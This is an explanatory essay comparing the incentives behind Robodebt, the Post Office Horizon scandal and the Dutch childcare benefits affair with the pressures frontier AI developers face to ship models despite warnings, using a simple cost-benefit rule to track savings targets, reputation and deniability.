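# Pressures to ship despite warnings: government agencies and commercial AI developers compared

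## What an organisation weighs when it is warned

A warned decision is an organisation's choice to launch, keep running, delay or withdraw a system after someone has reported a flaw in it. Public bodies in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands made many such decisions between 1999 and 2019 about systems that led to false claims of debt, theft or fraud, and for years they chose to carry on. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now make warned decisions while competing for customers and capital. Whether they face more or less pressure to ship than the public bodies did is a question about incentives, and answering it requires a way to describe incentives that applies to both ministers and chief executives.

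### Three public systems

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with what benefit recipients had declared, and told recipients to go online and explain any gap. If someone did not answer, or merely confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period and treated the result as the person's income in each of them, a method called income averaging. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a student earns $13,000 in six months of work, and earns nothing and claims benefit in the other six. Averaging gives her an income of $500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 she spent on benefit, so she seems to owe money. An expert who reported to the later inquiry explained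 in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which students in particular seldom have. Officials heard of the problem before the scheme began. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, recounted in the overview that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) that in late 2014 lawyers and policy staff at a second department, Social Services, pointed out that the law based benefit on actual fortnightly income. The government eventually refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke of more than 500,000 victims. He did not explain the count, which may include people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything.

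In 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that bugs could make Horizon show false losses and gains in a branch's accounts. Postmasters, who run branches under contract and had to cover any shortfall, began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived. For years the Post Office answered that the data were always accurate, and until 2013 it used them to prosecute people in England and Wales. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands more liable for money that had never gone missing. By the summer of 2025, about 10,000 eligible claimants had entered the redress schemes. According to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon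 scandal*, the inquiry's first volume linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal and reported that at least 59 more people had contemplated taking their lives.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair concerned an allowance that the tax authority pays parents towards childcare. A self-learning risk model picked out suspect applications for manual checks, and the Dutch data protection authority later judged its use of nationality discriminatory. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when they suspected a childcare organisation of fraud. Where they found an error, even a missing signature, they reclaimed the entire year's allowance. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), described this "all or nothing" approach and noted that it hit the poorest hardest, because parents on the lowest incomes received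 the largest allowances. In 2017 a ministry lawyer, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that stopping the benefits had been illegal and that some 300 parents should receive compensation. Her superiors discussed the memo and did nothing, according to Dutch News' *Senior civil servants did see ‘explosive’ benefit scandal memo* (2021). Thousands of families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and in January 2021 the government resigned. Much of the damage came from a rule that officials applied by hand to parents, some of whom the software had selected.

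### What AI developers release, and who warns them

A frontier AI developer trains a large model and sells access to it through a chat application, an interface that other firms build into their products, or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Some developers also publish the model for anyone to download. The same model may draft a letter for one customer and search for security holes for the next, so nobody at the company can list in advance everything that people will do with it. Robodebt, by contrast, had a single function, which its designers could have checked against payslips.

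These companies get warnings from their own safety researchers and engineers, from red teams (staff or contractors who attack a model to find its weak points), and from outside evaluators and government testing institutes with early access. After release, warnings also come from independent researchers and users. The company asked many of these people to look for problems. In Australia and Britain, insiders also saw the flaw first, but nobody had been assigned to look for it, and most of the later warnings came from people the system had already hurt. A company that commissions its warnings will find it harder to claim afterwards that it had none. It also gets used to them, and a release team that sees a list of known problems before every launch may come to treat the list as routine.

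### A rule for going on or stopping

The rule below is this reference's own bookkeeping device. It comes from no inquiry and no company, and nobody need believe that ministers or chief executives do sums of this kind. Its use is to keep track of which pressure acts where. The organisation goes on if

V + S > p × d × L

On the left, V is the gain from going on, such as debts recovered or subscriptions sold, and S is what the decision-maker would lose by stopping now, in savings, revenue, market position or reputation. On the right, p is the decision-maker's estimate of the probability that the flaw is real, d is the probability that someone traces the harm to the decision-maker in time to matter to them, and L is the loss they would then suffer.

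The words "in time" matter because inquiries can take many years. The Horizon inquiry published its first volume nearly 26 years after the roll-out began, and Holmes reported eight years after ministers had approved Robodebt. Plenty of people change jobs or retire in less time than that. L is also usually far smaller than the harm. Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* that victims of Horizon had received more than £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026. No Post Office manager deciding whether to believe a postmaster in 2003 stood to lose anything like that sum. The rule includes the victims' suffering only so far as it has consequences for the decision-maker. Someone with a conscience would add a further term on the right, p × C, where C is how much it would trouble him to know that he had done harm. That term has no d in it, since he will know whether or not anybody else finds out.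 Without it, the rule describes how incentives affect the decision when conscience does not settle it.

As an invented example, an agency might have V + S = 20, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 and L = 100. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is less than 20, so the agency goes ahead. A company in the same position but closely watched by outsiders might have d = 0.6. The right-hand side is then 30, which is more than 20, so the company stops. If a rival then announces a competing product, the company stands to lose its lead as well as the sales, and V + S rises to 60. Because 60 is more than 30, the company ships the product it would have held back a month earlier, even though the evidence about the flaw has not changed.

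Better evidence would not have stopped the agency. With d at 0.1, even certainty that the flaw is real (p = 1) would raise its expected loss only to 10. The agency would stop only if d rose above 0.4 or it faced a larger loss. For the racing company, certain exposure (d = 1) would raise the expected loss to 50, still below the threshold of 60. Certainty about the flaw would raise it to exactly 60, leaving the company indifferent between shipping and stopping. With p and d unchanged, L would have to exceed 200 for the company to stop.

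Each of the pressures that act on agencies and AI developers moves one or two of these terms.

| Pressure | What it is | Term it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Savings target | A sum that a government counts in its budget before the programme meant to save it has delivered | Raises S, because whoever halts the programme must find the money elsewhere |
| Ministerial reputation | The standing that a minister stakes on a policy | Raises S while the flaw is obscure, and L if it comes out |
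| Deniability | A decision-maker's ability to say credibly that nobody told him | Lowers d |
| Race pressure | The incentive to cut safety work because a rival may release first | Raises V and S, and leaves less time to find out p |
| Investor expectations | Growth that shareholders and lenders already count on | Raises V and S |
| Soft budget constraint | The expectation that the state will cover an organisation's losses | Lowers L |
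| Product liability | A maker's legal duty to pay for harm from a defective product | Raises L, up to what the maker can pay |

The limit in the last row matters for very large harms. A company is judgment-proof when the harm it may cause exceeds its assets, and a bigger disaster then adds nothing to the damages it can expect to pay.

The terms also change while a system runs. Stopping late amounts to admitting that the earlier decisions to continue were wrong, so S includes the trouble that stopping causes over past conduct. In Australia, for example, the responsible minister announced on 19 November 2019 that the government would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and people with such debts began a class action the same day. Holmes thought that the government should have abandoned Robodebt or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, when it would have had far fewer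 debts to undo. Revision was possible because, before Robodebt, the department had used the same data mismatches only as a reason for a compliance officer to open a file, about 20,000 times a year, and it could have gone back to that. Such a repair can be added to the rule as a third option with its own V and S, but the rule is clearest when the choice is yes or no.

### Push and counter-pressure

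People who ask whether AI developers are under "more pressure to ship" than a welfare department often don't separate the strength of the push to ship, which is the left-hand side of the rule, from the strength of the forces against it, which is the right-hand side. An onlooker who sees only that an organisation went ahead cannot tell whether the push was strong or the forces against it were weak.

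The invented agency and the racing company both go ahead despite the warning. The company's push is 60 and its counter-pressure 30, while the agency's are 20 and 5. The company is under more pressure on balance if we subtract, with an excess of 30 against the agency's 15, but the agency is under more if we divide, because its push is four times its counter-pressure and the company's is only twice. The right measure depends on the remedy. Someone who wants to strengthen outside scrutiny needs the ratio, since doubling the counter-pressure would bring the company to the point of indifference, while the agency would need four times what it has. Someone who wants to reduce the push, for example by getting rivals to agree on a slower pace, needs the difference, which is how far the push must fall to reach that point.

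In the three public cases, the weakness of the checks is easier to document than the strength of the pressure to proceed. In the preface to her report, Holmes named four bodies that should have hindered Robodebt but did not, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the tribunal that hears welfare appeals. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017 that he was satisfied it raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers then cited him against every critic. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary of the commission's findings by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, so the scheme continued for almost three more years. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019, and the House of Representatives committee concluded in its report that judges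 and administrators had reinforced each other.

The way the cases ended supports the same conclusion. Two applications to the Federal Court forced the Australian government to act. Some 555 claimants had to sue the Post Office before a judge accepted, in 2019, that their main contentions about Horizon were right. The Dutch state secretary suspended compulsory recovery of the debts in November 2019 only because parliament insisted. In each country, somebody outside the organisation raised d or L, and the organisation changed its conduct. This does not prove that the push was weak, and in Australia it had probably faded by then, since officials had realised that the scheme would never reach its promised savings. The sample is also biased, because these three affairs are famous for warnings that failed. An agency that drops a bad scheme on its lawyers' advice does not face a royal commission.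 The cases are therefore good evidence of how the pressures override warnings, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

### Legal warnings and risk warnings

A comparison between these public bodies and AI developers has to allow for a difference in what the warnings were about. The Robodebt warnings were largely about legality. The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, could say whether the Social Security Act allowed a department to raise a debt on averaged income alone. The department asked him only in 2019, with a court case pending. He advised in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly earnings, and the minister's announcement followed within two months. In the terms of the rule, his advice raised p from whatever value officials had chosen to nearly 1, and they could have asked for it in 2014.

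Even so, the law did not look equally clear at every stage. In 2014 lawyers at Social Services wrote that averaging *might* not be consistent with the legislation, while a policy advice from the same time was firmer. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports the November 2014 advice in the firmer form, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In 2017 another in-house lawyer advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case to support this. Dutch officials had stronger legal support. When the tax authority asked the State Advocate, the government's outside counsel, about the strict approach in 2009, he called it "arguable" and recommended judging each case on its merits. The authority chose the strict reading, and the courts let it stand for about a decade. An official who thought in 2015 that the critics were probably wrong about "all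 or nothing" had the country's top administrative court on his side. He had no such excuse for the sudden stopping of payments to whole groups of parents, a practice that Palmen's memo addressed and the same court had condemned by the summer of 2017.

Horizon raised a factual question about whether the software was creating false shortfalls. It could be answered, but only with technical knowledge and access to the system's records, and a postmaster with an unexplained gap in the till had neither. Because the bugs appeared only intermittently, each complaint looked like one person's carelessness or dishonesty.

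Most warnings about frontier models concern a risk, and they are harder to settle than any of these. A tester might report that a model ignored an instruction in 3 of 100 trials, or that it gave advice a skilled attacker could use. Even an accurate report may not show how often the same thing will happen among millions of users, whether the safeguards will hold, or whether the attacker could have found the advice elsewhere. No authority can settle these questions the way a Solicitor-General's opinion can settle a legal one. More testing reduces the doubt, which is an argument for delay, but tests are much better at showing that a dangerous behaviour exists than that it does not.

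A small disagreement about p can then decide whether a company ships. If a rare disaster would cost the company 2,500, with d at 0.6 and V + S at 20 (these figures are also invented), the right-hand side is 30 when managers put p at 0.02, and they stop. When they put p at 0.01, it is 15, and they ship. Two honest experts could easily differ by one percentage point, and one expert's estimate could shift by as much after hearing the sales forecast. An observer can therefore infer less about motives from a decision to ship despite a risk warning than from Robodebt's continuation. An executive may have weighed the warning fairly and judged the danger small. But executives can also persuade themselves of the lower estimate much more easily than a department's officials can persuade themselves that a statute doesn't apply.

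### Harm before release

The public systems harmed people by being used, and the harm grew with the scale of use, so stopping them would have prevented further harm. Robodebt went from a trial on about 1,000 people in mid-2016 to 20,000 letters a week that September, and complaints followed within months. If the department had stopped sending letters, it would have raised no more false debts.

A frontier model can be dangerous even if its developer holds back the release. Developers let some models write and run code during training and testing, and a model that can connect to the internet can reach other people's computers. Employees use unreleased models to work on the company's own software, where a fault may spread unnoticed into later products. Thieves can also copy a model that the company has decided not to sell.

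The rule therefore applies separately to training a model further, using it inside the company, giving it to selected customers and selling it to everyone, and its terms differ for each decision. An unreleased model still has a large V if it speeds up the company's research. S may be higher or lower for halting a training run than for postponing a launch, depending on what the company has promised and to whom. The term that falls most sharply for internal use is d, because outsiders seldom see what happens inside the company unless the harm reaches one of them. Suppose a model has a suspected flaw with p = 0.5 and L = 100. For public release, V + S is 20 and d is 0.6, so the company stops because 20 is less than pdL, which is 30. For internal use, V + S is only 10, but d is 0.1, so pdL is 5 and the company goes on. It can then truthfully announce that it has delayed the launch on safety grounds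 while its engineers keep working with the model every day.

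## Budget targets and savings counted in advance

A savings target can influence decisions about a system before the system has ever run. Suppose an agency tells the finance ministry that a new compliance programme will recover $400 million over four years. The ministry reviews the costing, ministers approve the measure, and the sum enters the forward estimates, the projections of revenue and spending that Australian governments publish for the budget year and the following three years. Ministers then treat the money as available for a new programme or a promised surplus. If a lawyer reports six months later that the programme is illegal, whoever halts it must find $400 million elsewhere or publish and explain a worse budget balance, even though the agency has not yet recovered any money.

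In the rule V + S > p × d × L, this is a rise in S. With invented values of 10 for V, 0.5 for p, 0.3 for d and 100 for L, the right-hand side is 15. If the lawyer speaks up before the budget, S is near zero and the agency drops the idea, because 10 is less than 15. If she speaks up afterwards, dropping it would also leave the minister with a budget gap to fill. If that raises S to 10, the left-hand side is 20 and the programme goes ahead. Her advice, the law and the expected recoveries are the same in both cases.

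A minister who withdraws a savings measure from the budget has to fill the gap with options that he and his colleagues liked less, because they have usually taken the easier savings already. Finn Pratt headed the Department of Social Services when Robodebt began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), he told the Royal Commission that the choice depended partly on whether a measure would pass the Senate and whether its savings were "worth the political pain".

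It can be reasonable to count savings in advance, because a government has to forecast its finances and an agency may neglect a saving that nobody expects of it. The problem is counting a doubtful saving as if it were certain. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a $1.1 billion measure is illegal and will therefore bring in nothing, she should enter $550 million. She can do that only if someone tells her about the doubt, and the Robodebt proposal reached cabinet without the legal advice against it.

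### Robodebt's sums

In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government announced its Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments package, which it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of that was to come from the income-matching measure that became Robodebt, according to Holmes's overview in Tasmanian Times. Officials planned 866,857 reviews of possible overpayments from three past financial years and estimated gross savings of $1.1 billion. That averages about $1,270 per review, including reviews that would find no overpayment.

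The designers could not simply add a human check, because compliance officers working at the old pace of about 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to get through the reviews. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make recipients respond online. Bringing the officers back would have fixed the flaw but removed most of the savings, so to anyone with a target to meet, repairing the scheme looked nearly as costly as abandoning it.

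Accounts of the scheme's failure usually cite expected savings much larger than $1.7 billion. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, for example, put them at $4.7 billion. The estimate rose to $4.772 billion because the government extended the scheme twice. Its 2015 mid-year budget update added two more years of recipients' past income, and the 2016–17 update added another three.

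| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | Savings from income matching, as officials estimated them for ministers in February 2015 |
| $1.1 billion | Gross savings from the same reviews in the proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 |
| $1.7 billion | Expected savings over five years from the whole package of May 2015, including measures other than Robodebt |
| $4.772 billion | Savings budgeted for Robodebt from 2014–15 to 2021–22, with the extensions |
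| $406.196 million | Estimated savings that it delivered |
| $971.391 million | Estimated cost of setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme |
| $565.195 million | Net cost, which is the cost minus the savings delivered |

If the $1.1 billion and the $4.772 billion rest on the same accounting basis, more than three quarters of the final target came from the extensions. The second extension was the stranger of the two because the government announced it in December 2016 and it ran to the financial year 2017–18, which had not begun. Ministers were counting on recoveries from people who had not yet earned the income they would supposedly misreport. The Attorney-General's Department noted that these savings had been part of the governing coalition's election commitments and contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. Public complaints about the scheme gathered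 momentum in the same month, so the warnings were getting stronger just as the government increased the savings it stood to lose by heeding them.

The scheme saved about 8.5 cents for each dollar of savings budgeted, and cost $2.39 for each dollar it saved. The Commonwealth accepted the net figure as correct. Some of the cost came from suspending and undoing the scheme, including legal fees, so an official looking at the accounts in 2017 would have seen a lower cost per dollar saved. The totals also don't show how a lawful version would have performed.

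The forecast was weak for reasons largely unrelated to the law. A mismatch between tax and welfare records does not always mean an overpayment, but the forecasters treated hundreds of thousands of mismatches as debts. Holmes pointed out that officers had already picked the most promising files to review, so the 20,000 or so reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money. The online system then failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

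### Drafting under a deadline

The idea came from the department's customer compliance branch, whose staff were under growing pressure in 2014 to do more compliance work. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that the proposal was going forward without testing with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Jason Ryman, a director who helped to develop the idea, shared her reservations but felt that he had no time to act on them. The department's own analysis in 2014 also found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff reached by hand. This shows that averaging rarely gave the right amount, but it doesn't measure the harm, because a difference can be only a few dollars.

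The cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee nevertheless approved the proposal within six weeks. The department submitted it to the Minister for Social Services on 12 February 2015 and had a budget version by 3 March, and the committee approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that it was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, which suggests that each was likely to get little attention. Holmes concluded that the perceived need to "just get it done" left concerns about the immature proposal unspoken or unheard.

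The Canberra Times reported that she had found the time frames "unprecedented". In the Attorney-General's Department's more qualified account, the commission accepted that tight timetables are not unusual in budget work but thought this one was too short for such a large and complex measure. The second account is more worrying for other schemes, because if proposals ordinarily go from a minister to cabinet approval in six weeks, other half-tested ideas can be approved in the same way.

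New legislation would have disrupted the timetable and might have ended the measure. Crikey reported that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, told her counterpart at Social Services that the minister, Scott Morrison, wanted a version that needed no legislation because bills were hard to pass through the Senate. This is Golightly's second-hand account of what Morrison wanted, but it is consistent with the budget timing, since a saving that needs Senate approval may come too late for the budget year in which ministers want to count it.

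The savings also gave officials a motive to keep quiet about the method. Holmes concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal would mislead cabinet and stayed silent. Holmes found that Campbell knew Morrison wanted the proposal and that the promised savings were impossible without averaging. Campbell had called her failure to correct it an oversight. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct, but that Mark Withnell, one of her general managers, had done so by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they were preparing the submission. Pressure to save money helps explain such conduct, but many officials under the same pressure objected in writing.

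Four of Holmes's six recommendations on the budget process would require legal doubts to appear in the papers that ministers see. The other two would make departments document the assumptions and data sources behind savings from compliance measures, and give them to the finance department for testing. She evidently thought that officials could win a place in the budget with a number that nobody outside had properly checked. A high estimate helps a department compete for approval, and any shortfall appears years later, possibly under another minister. All six recommendations apply before approval, when they could raise p or lower the forecast. They would be much less help to a minister who learns of the flaw after he and his colleagues have spent the money.

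### The Dutch demand that enforcement pay for itself

In spring 2013 Dutch television reported that criminals had been bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claim allowances and go home. Members of parliament attacked the state secretary responsible for the tax authority and demanded tougher enforcement. The authority stepped up its anti-fraud work, on the understanding that it would recover at least its own cost. The House of Representatives committee that reported in December 2020 treated both the political demand and this business case as part of the background to the childcare benefits affair.

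A cost-recovery requirement favours the "all or nothing" approach to reclaiming allowances, even though it sounds modest beside a contribution to a balanced budget. To take invented figures, if a parent receives €10,000 and cannot document €500 of it, a proportionate official reclaims €500 and a strict one reclaims the full €10,000. An anti-fraud team that costs €1 million a year would need 2,000 such cases to pay for itself under the proportionate approach, but only 100 under the strict one. The rule that did the most damage to families was therefore also the easiest way to meet the requirement on paper. In practice, a demand for €10,000 might bring in much less, because parents on low incomes often could not repay such sums.

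It is hard to tell how much the requirement contributed. The tax authority had adopted the "all or nothing" approach years earlier, so the requirement cannot have produced it, but it gave managers a reason to keep it. Politicians were also calling for severity for its own sake, and a second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, traced the hardening of Dutch anti-fraud policy to well before 2013. An official who ignored a warning in 2014 could have been responding to the business case or to the last parliamentary debate. Robodebt is better evidence of the effect of a savings target, because the commission there could trace a particular sum from the proposal to the budget and into the running of the scheme.

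### Goals that nobody counts

A welfare agency is supposed to pay the right people the right amount, treat them decently, obey the law and recover overpayments, but superiors can easily measure only some of this. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models the consequences, and a simplified version of their model fits a debt-recovery office well.

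Suppose an official divides her time between raising debts and checking that they are correct. Her superiors can count debts but cannot see how carefully she checks, so she receives a fixed salary plus a reward for each hour she spends raising debts. If both tasks are equally tiring, moving an hour from checking to debt-raising takes no extra effort and increases her reward. She therefore spends all her time raising debts, however small the gain. Where checking is essential, the employer may do better to remove the reward for debt-raising, pay only the fixed salary and rely on her willingness to do some of each.

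Public servants mostly get a plain salary. In *The Internal Organization of Government* (1994), Jean Tirole attributed the weak formal incentives in public agencies partly to their having several goals that are hard to measure and to weigh against one another, and he argued that career concerns play a large part in motivating officials. But if promotion comes to depend on one number, officials' pay in effect depends on that number too, even with no bonus in their contracts. The political scientist James Q. Wilson had described the effect in *Bureaucracy* (1989), observing that work with measurable results tends to drive out work whose results nobody can measure.

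Under Robodebt, the errors themselves also improved the measured result. If an office raises 100 debts of $1,000 each, 40 of them false, it reports $100,000. A second office with the same cases checks the payslips, drops the 40 false debts and reports $60,000, after spending more on staff. The careful office looks 40 per cent worse on the measure that counts towards the target. False debts could pass as successes in the public debate early in 2017 too. The department said that about 80 per cent of its initial letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20 per cent error rate. Both sides treated a debt as evidence that the letter was justified. But the department could produce a debt by averaging the income of someone who had never replied, so the true error rate could have been far higher.

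Staff who dealt with individual files could see this. Early in 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote that she and her colleagues were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to Macdonald. She raised her concerns with her supervisor, then with more senior managers, and a year later with Campbell herself. She was warning about the quality of the debts to managers who were responsible for the quantity. The theory explains well how managers could fail to take in such a warning, but not why officials hid legal advice from an investigator, which took deliberate effort.

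### An agency that cannot go bankrupt

People sometimes argue that public agencies must be under less pressure than companies because agencies don't go bankrupt. The argument rests on the soft budget constraint, a concept the Hungarian economist János Kornai developed around 1980 to explain the behaviour of state-owned firms in socialist economies. Managers of these firms expected the state to cover any losses through subsidies, tax relief or loans they would never have to repay, so they had little fear of closure and little reason to control costs.

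Robodebt fits part of this description. When the online system failed, the government paid people to do the work intended for the computer. No lender could stop the scheme, and the department continued after it ended, even though it had cost more than twice what it saved. A company whose only product lost money on that scale would have needed investors willing to keep funding it despite the losses. The agency's L, insofar as it meant financial ruin, was close to zero.

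People in a department whose survival is guaranteed can still feel pressure. A missed target threatens the standing of the minister who promised the money and the prospects of the officials who said they could deliver it. In mid-2015 the department ran a pilot in two phases, with 1,000 and then 1,600 recipients, and about 60 per cent of them did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell, but a November email recorded Withnell's decision not to send it to her. Holmes thought that Campbell may have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or that her subordinates may have been afraid to bring her bad news. Either way, it was uncomfortable to report that the savings were in doubt. Holmes wrote that, in the period after the online launch in 2016, the focus on savings and promises meant it was "never an option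 to stop".

Much of the evidence for this pressure should be treated with caution, because it comes from officials explaining their own conduct to a Royal Commission, and pressure is a convenient explanation. It is also unclear what would have happened to a manager who reported in 2016 that the savings were not there. But people decide based on what they expect to lose, and these officials behaved as if they expected to lose a good deal.

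A government agency can't go bankrupt, but its managers can still face financial pressure to continue a project. Robodebt had a firm savings target and only a loose limit on costs. The target gave officials a reason to press on, and the loose limit removed a check that might have stopped them, since a private lender would eventually have asked why the scheme cost more than it brought in. An AI company that has signed long contracts for computing capacity has also committed money it expects to earn later, but it owes that money to suppliers who can sue.

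The target could stay in the budget even after officials stopped expecting the scheme to meet it. Suppose a budget still counts on $2 billion from a scheme, but officials privately expect $300 million. Stopping the scheme would lose $300 million, but the minister who stops it must announce a $2 billion gap. If he carries on, the shortfall appears gradually over successive budget updates, and some of it will fall to his successor. The Australian Government's *Government Response* to the Royal Commission described Robodebt as a budget measure that the Abbott government introduced, the Turnbull government expanded and the Morrison government defended until the last minute. A Labor government was writing about its opponents, but the sequence is accurate. Each new government inherited the forecast along with the scheme, and whichever one stopped it would have to admit that the forecast savings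 had never existed.

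## Ministers' reputations and political deniability

R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) may explain why ministers find such an admission so hard. It argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. Psychologists had already found a similar pattern in choices about money, and in 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Their subjects were students choosing between gambles, so there is no reason to expect the same number in elections.

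If a scheme takes $1,000 from each of 400,000 people and spreads the $400 million over ten million taxpayers, each taxpayer gains $40 and the total gains equal the total losses. But if losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the losses are equivalent to $900 million. The political gap is probably even wider, because someone who loses $1,000 may write to her member of parliament, while hardly anyone notices $40.

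Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) helps to explain why ministers pursued Robodebt despite the risk of blame. Hood splits blame into two perceptions: that somebody suffered avoidable harm, and that a particular person or body was responsible for it. A politician can try to change either. Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016 to 2017, spoke repeatedly of a war on welfare "rorting", an Australian term for cheating. Voters who think that cheats are paying back what they took see no harm to blame anyone for.

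Hood describes politicians who blur responsibility by delegating unpopular work, moving people between posts, or adopting fixed procedures so that nobody seems to have used any judgement. Weaver adds "circling the wagons", or sharing the blame so widely that no individual stands out. Robodebt had most of these features. One department was responsible for the law and another ran the scheme, a computer raised the debts, and the minister for human services changed four times between 2015 and 2019. Governments arrange themselves like this for ordinary reasons, and the arrangement can deflect blame even if nobody planned it that way.

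### The cost of admitting and the chance of being caught

Under the rule V + S > p × d × L, a minister's reputation raises S, what he loses by stopping, and deniability lowers d, his chance of being caught. In an invented example, V is 4, S is 5, p is 0.9, d is 0.2 and L is 60. Going on is worth 9 to the minister, but his expected loss is 10.8, so he stops. If he had vouched for the scheme on television last month, S would be 20, and L would be 80 because exposure would hurt him more. He would then go on, since 24 is more than 14.4. A colleague who said nothing in public, but arranged to hear bad news only by telephone, has the same values as in the first case except that d is 0.1. He also goes on, since 9 is more than 5.4.

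Strict record-keeping that returned d to 0.2 would stop the quiet minister, but the minister who went on television would continue until d exceeded one third. A review date fixed in advance might work better for him, because he could drop the scheme then without seeming to retreat.

It is hard for a minister to protect his reputation and keep deniability at the same time. Once he vouches for a figure, he can escape blame for it later only by showing that his officials supplied it. He therefore benefits from officials who give him written assurances and keep their doubts to themselves. Outsiders will also struggle to tell deniability from ignorance, because a minister who never heard of a flaw, and so really did think one unlikely, leaves much the same files as a minister who took care not to hear of it.

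### How the 2014 advice disappeared

The Department of Social Services did not pass on its 2014 legal advice about averaging to Human Services, the department designing Robodebt, SBS reported from the Royal Commission. But in January 2015, according to Macdonald, Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager at Social Services, emailed Human Services to say that his department did not support the proposal and thought it likely to be unlawful. A paper of 12 February sought permission from Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, to develop the idea, but on Holmes's reading it also recognised that averaging would need new legislation.

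Two weeks later the objection was no longer in the draft. On 27 February Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager whom the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found corrupt, told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging and added a statement that the scheme would not change how the department assessed income. The version that went to cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The campaign group Self Employed Australia reprints the passage in its *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

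Withnell's deception is only part of the explanation. By the time the committee met on 25 March, the two officials he had misled knew that the scheme still used averaging. They had come to accept the argument that this was no different in principle from the old practice, in which compliance officers averaged only after looking for better evidence and finding none. Robodebt used averaging without first looking for better evidence. Their superior Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, apparently still believed that averaging had been removed.

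Morrison had approved a paper that said the scheme needed legislation, then took to cabinet a document that said it did not. Holmes thought that he should have noticed the change and could not rely on the second document without asking why it differed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. It reasoned that departments often settled such differences while drafting, and that ministers treated the final document as a guarantee from the departments' secretaries. In the weeks before a budget, the cabinet committee met constantly, for four to six hours at a time, and worked from the finance department's summaries, paying little attention to the attached proposals. If Morrison had asked, the head of his department would probably have replied that the department now understood better how the scheme complied with the law.

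That last point is the strongest objection to Holmes's criticism, since the question she wanted Morrison to ask might only have brought him another false assurance. The other points are weaker. Much of the account of how the committee worked comes from Morrison's own evidence, although nobody contradicted it. The investigators also argued that a minister who suspected a deception would have spoken up because he would have seen a high chance that it would soon come out. In the terms of the rule, they assumed a high d. But the government did not give up averaging until November 2019, more than four and a half years later, and by then Morrison was prime minister.

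The Royal Commission also accepted the minister's evidence that he never asked for a version without legislation. No official who testified had heard him ask for one. The claim that he wanted one came from Golightly at Human Services, who died before the Commission began, so it could not ask her where she had got it. If she was guessing at his wishes, her guess had the same effect as an order but left nothing that could be traced to him.

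### Drafts, telephone calls and a dropped court case

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017, he asked for legal advice on averaging. Social Services sent him the 2014 advice and more favourable advice from 2017 in a single document. The department falsely told him that Human Services had adjusted the scheme after the earlier objections. It also held back the instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice was about the same scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. At Human Services, the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, did not warn executives about the legal risk, and Holmes concluded that "she knew that such advice was unwanted by them" (quoted in InQueensland, 2023). The later investigation cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct.

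Human Services had meanwhile hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme. It paid in full but never received the final report, which was nearly finished. Holmes blamed Kathryn Campbell, the department's head. The anti-corruption investigators thought it more likely that Golightly had cancelled the report, and cited evidence that both women worried about leaks and freedom of information requests. PwC's files contained no record of the instruction. Nine years on, one of the women had died, and the two official inquiries had reached different conclusions about who gave it.

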